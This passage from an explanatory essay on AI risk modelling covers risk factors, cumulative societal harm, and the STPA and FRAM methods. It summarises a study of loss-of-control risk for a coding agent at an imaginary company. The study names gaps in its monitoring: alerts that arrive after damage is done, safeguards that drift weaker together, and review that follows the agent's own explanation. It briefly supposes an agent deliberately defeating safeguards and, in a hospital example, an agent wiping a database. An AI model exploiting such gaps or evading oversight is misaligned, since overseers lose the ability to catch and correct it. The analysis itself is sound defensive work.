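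In the hospital example, the hazard is a deletion by the agent, exposure is the number of hospitals that read from the database, and vulnerability is how badly each hospital copes without records. Suppose the agent wipes the database once in ten years, 20 hospitals depend on it, and each has to cancel 100 operations. The expected loss is

0.1 · 20 · 100 = 200 operations a year.

The loss can fall without any change to the agent. It falls to 60 if staff practise working on paper and cancel only 30 each, or to 50 if the group instead splits the database so that a deletion affects only five hospitals.

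For a single hospital group, both terms fit easily into deployment context. They fit less well when thousands of systems weaken the same society. Suppose 1,000 AI products each reduce a country's ability to cope with a crisis by 0.1%, perhaps because people forget skills they no longer use. An assessor would reasonably ignore 0.1%, so every product would pass. Together, the products would leave the country with about 37% of its original ability. Each assessor could record how fragile the country already was, but none would be responsible for the combined effect.

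Weak AI systems can contribute to risks with causes outside a single system as easily as powerful ones can. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how narrow AI could lead indirectly to existential risk, without assuming that anyone builds human-level AI. A framework that covers only systems above a high capability threshold would leave out most of the systems involved.

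### Unsafe combinations of working parts

An accident can also happen when every part of a system works as intended. Suppose the hospital's maintenance agent locks the records while it installs an update, and the backup program skips any night when the records are locked. Both rules are sensible. But if the supplier starts releasing updates every night, the hospital stops making backups, and an engineer who looks only for failed parts will not find the cause.

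*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which it credits to Leveson and Thomas, as a method for finding problems in the interactions among software, physical parts and people. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they receive in return. For each control action, such as an order to stop an agent, the analyst asks how it could lead to harm, for example by coming too late. Engineers have mostly used STPA where everyone agrees on what counts as unsafe, such as a plane crash. What counts as unsafe is often less clear for AI.

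In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI agent that writes code inside an imaginary large AI company. They based the company on public documents and assumed it already had monitoring, code review, access limits and restricted environments for at least some agents.

| Method | Question | One finding |
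| --- | --- | --- |
| System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Do the published plans give every safety task to someone? | The plans do not say who has the authority to pause or restrict an agent |
| STPA | How could a control action be unsafe? | Staff stop the agent only after it has done the damage |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | Can ordinary variation cause harm when nothing fails? | Several safeguards weaken together under the same pressures |

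The STPA analysis shows how the company's monitoring could fail to prevent damage even if it detects every bad change. For example, an agent's change might go live after 10 minutes, while the alert arrives after 30. A list of factors would still include this monitoring as a safeguard.

FRAM also revealed a slower problem, which develops over several months as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything, and review more code in the same amount of time. One set of company policies governs the developers, the agent, the code review and the monitoring. Each decision is reasonable, but they all reduce safety and have the same causes, mainly a wish to work faster and growing trust in the agent. If four independent safeguards each miss 10% of problems, only 0.01% of problems get past all four. If each safeguard drifts until it misses 30%, 0.81% get through, 81 times as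 many. An auditor who checked only one safeguard would see that its miss rate had tripled, but not how much the total risk had grown.

An AI agent's own work can weaken the checks on it. As the agent writes more of a company's code and tests, its mistakes become part of the standard people use to judge its later work. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently.

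Carlucci and colleagues did not observe a real company, so these problems are possible but unconfirmed. A company may have given someone the authority to pause an agent without saying so publicly. The researchers used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and other analysts might have produced a different list. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the safeguards, so it could miss an agent that is trying to do so. The researchers gave no probabilities because they thought figures from public documents would look more reliable than they were.

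A Bayesian network could include the shared pressure on the four safeguards and the hurried upgrade at the hospital, but the modeller has to know about these causes first. These methods are therefore most useful for finding causes, which a modeller with better data can then quantify.

### When outside causes act through the four factors

Let F stand for the values of all four factors for one system, S for an outside cause and Y for the harm. The general reply is that the four factors are a sufficient set, whatever S is:

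P(Y | F, S) ≈ P(Y | F).

This holds when the outside cause acts by changing F. Pressure on Uber's engineers led them to switch off the brake, and competition can lead a developer to weaken its safeguards. In both cases, an assessor who measures the safeguards correctly has already included the effect.

Forecasts are different, because nobody can measure the safeguards of a system that does not exist yet. The modeller has to consider each possible value of F and how likely it is, given the outside cause:

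P(Y | S) = Σ P(Y | F) · P(F | S).

Here S still acts only through F, but leaving it out would make the forecast worse.

The reply fails when the harm comes from the interaction itself. Take a simplified version of the driving experiment with two cars, in which an ambulance gets through only if both pull over to the same side:

| | Other car pulls left | Other car pulls right |
| --- | --- | --- |
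| This car pulls left | Clear | Blocked |
| This car pulls right | Blocked | Clear |

If half of all cars follow each rule, the chance of a blocked road is 50% whichever rule this car follows. A modeller who studied only this car would conclude that its rule made no difference, even though knowing both cars' rules would be enough to predict the result every time.

Someone defending the claim that the four factors are enough could count the other car's rule as part of this car's deployment context. But the claim would then be true by definition, because "context" would mean everything outside the system, including the objectives and capabilities of every other system. It would no longer help the modeller decide what to look for. Interactions are also hard to predict within a single system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists as an open question which combinations of capabilities, propensities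 and deployment conditions create more risk than the sum of their parts.

A modeller can test whether a model of one system is enough by keeping that system's properties fixed and changing its surroundings. By this test, a model of one car is enough in the Uber case, but a model of one agent is not enough in the example of the three discoveries. The hospital group can do a similar test by running its maintenance agent and backup program together for a night on a copy of the records. If each supplier tests only its own product, both products can pass and the hospital can still end up without a backup.
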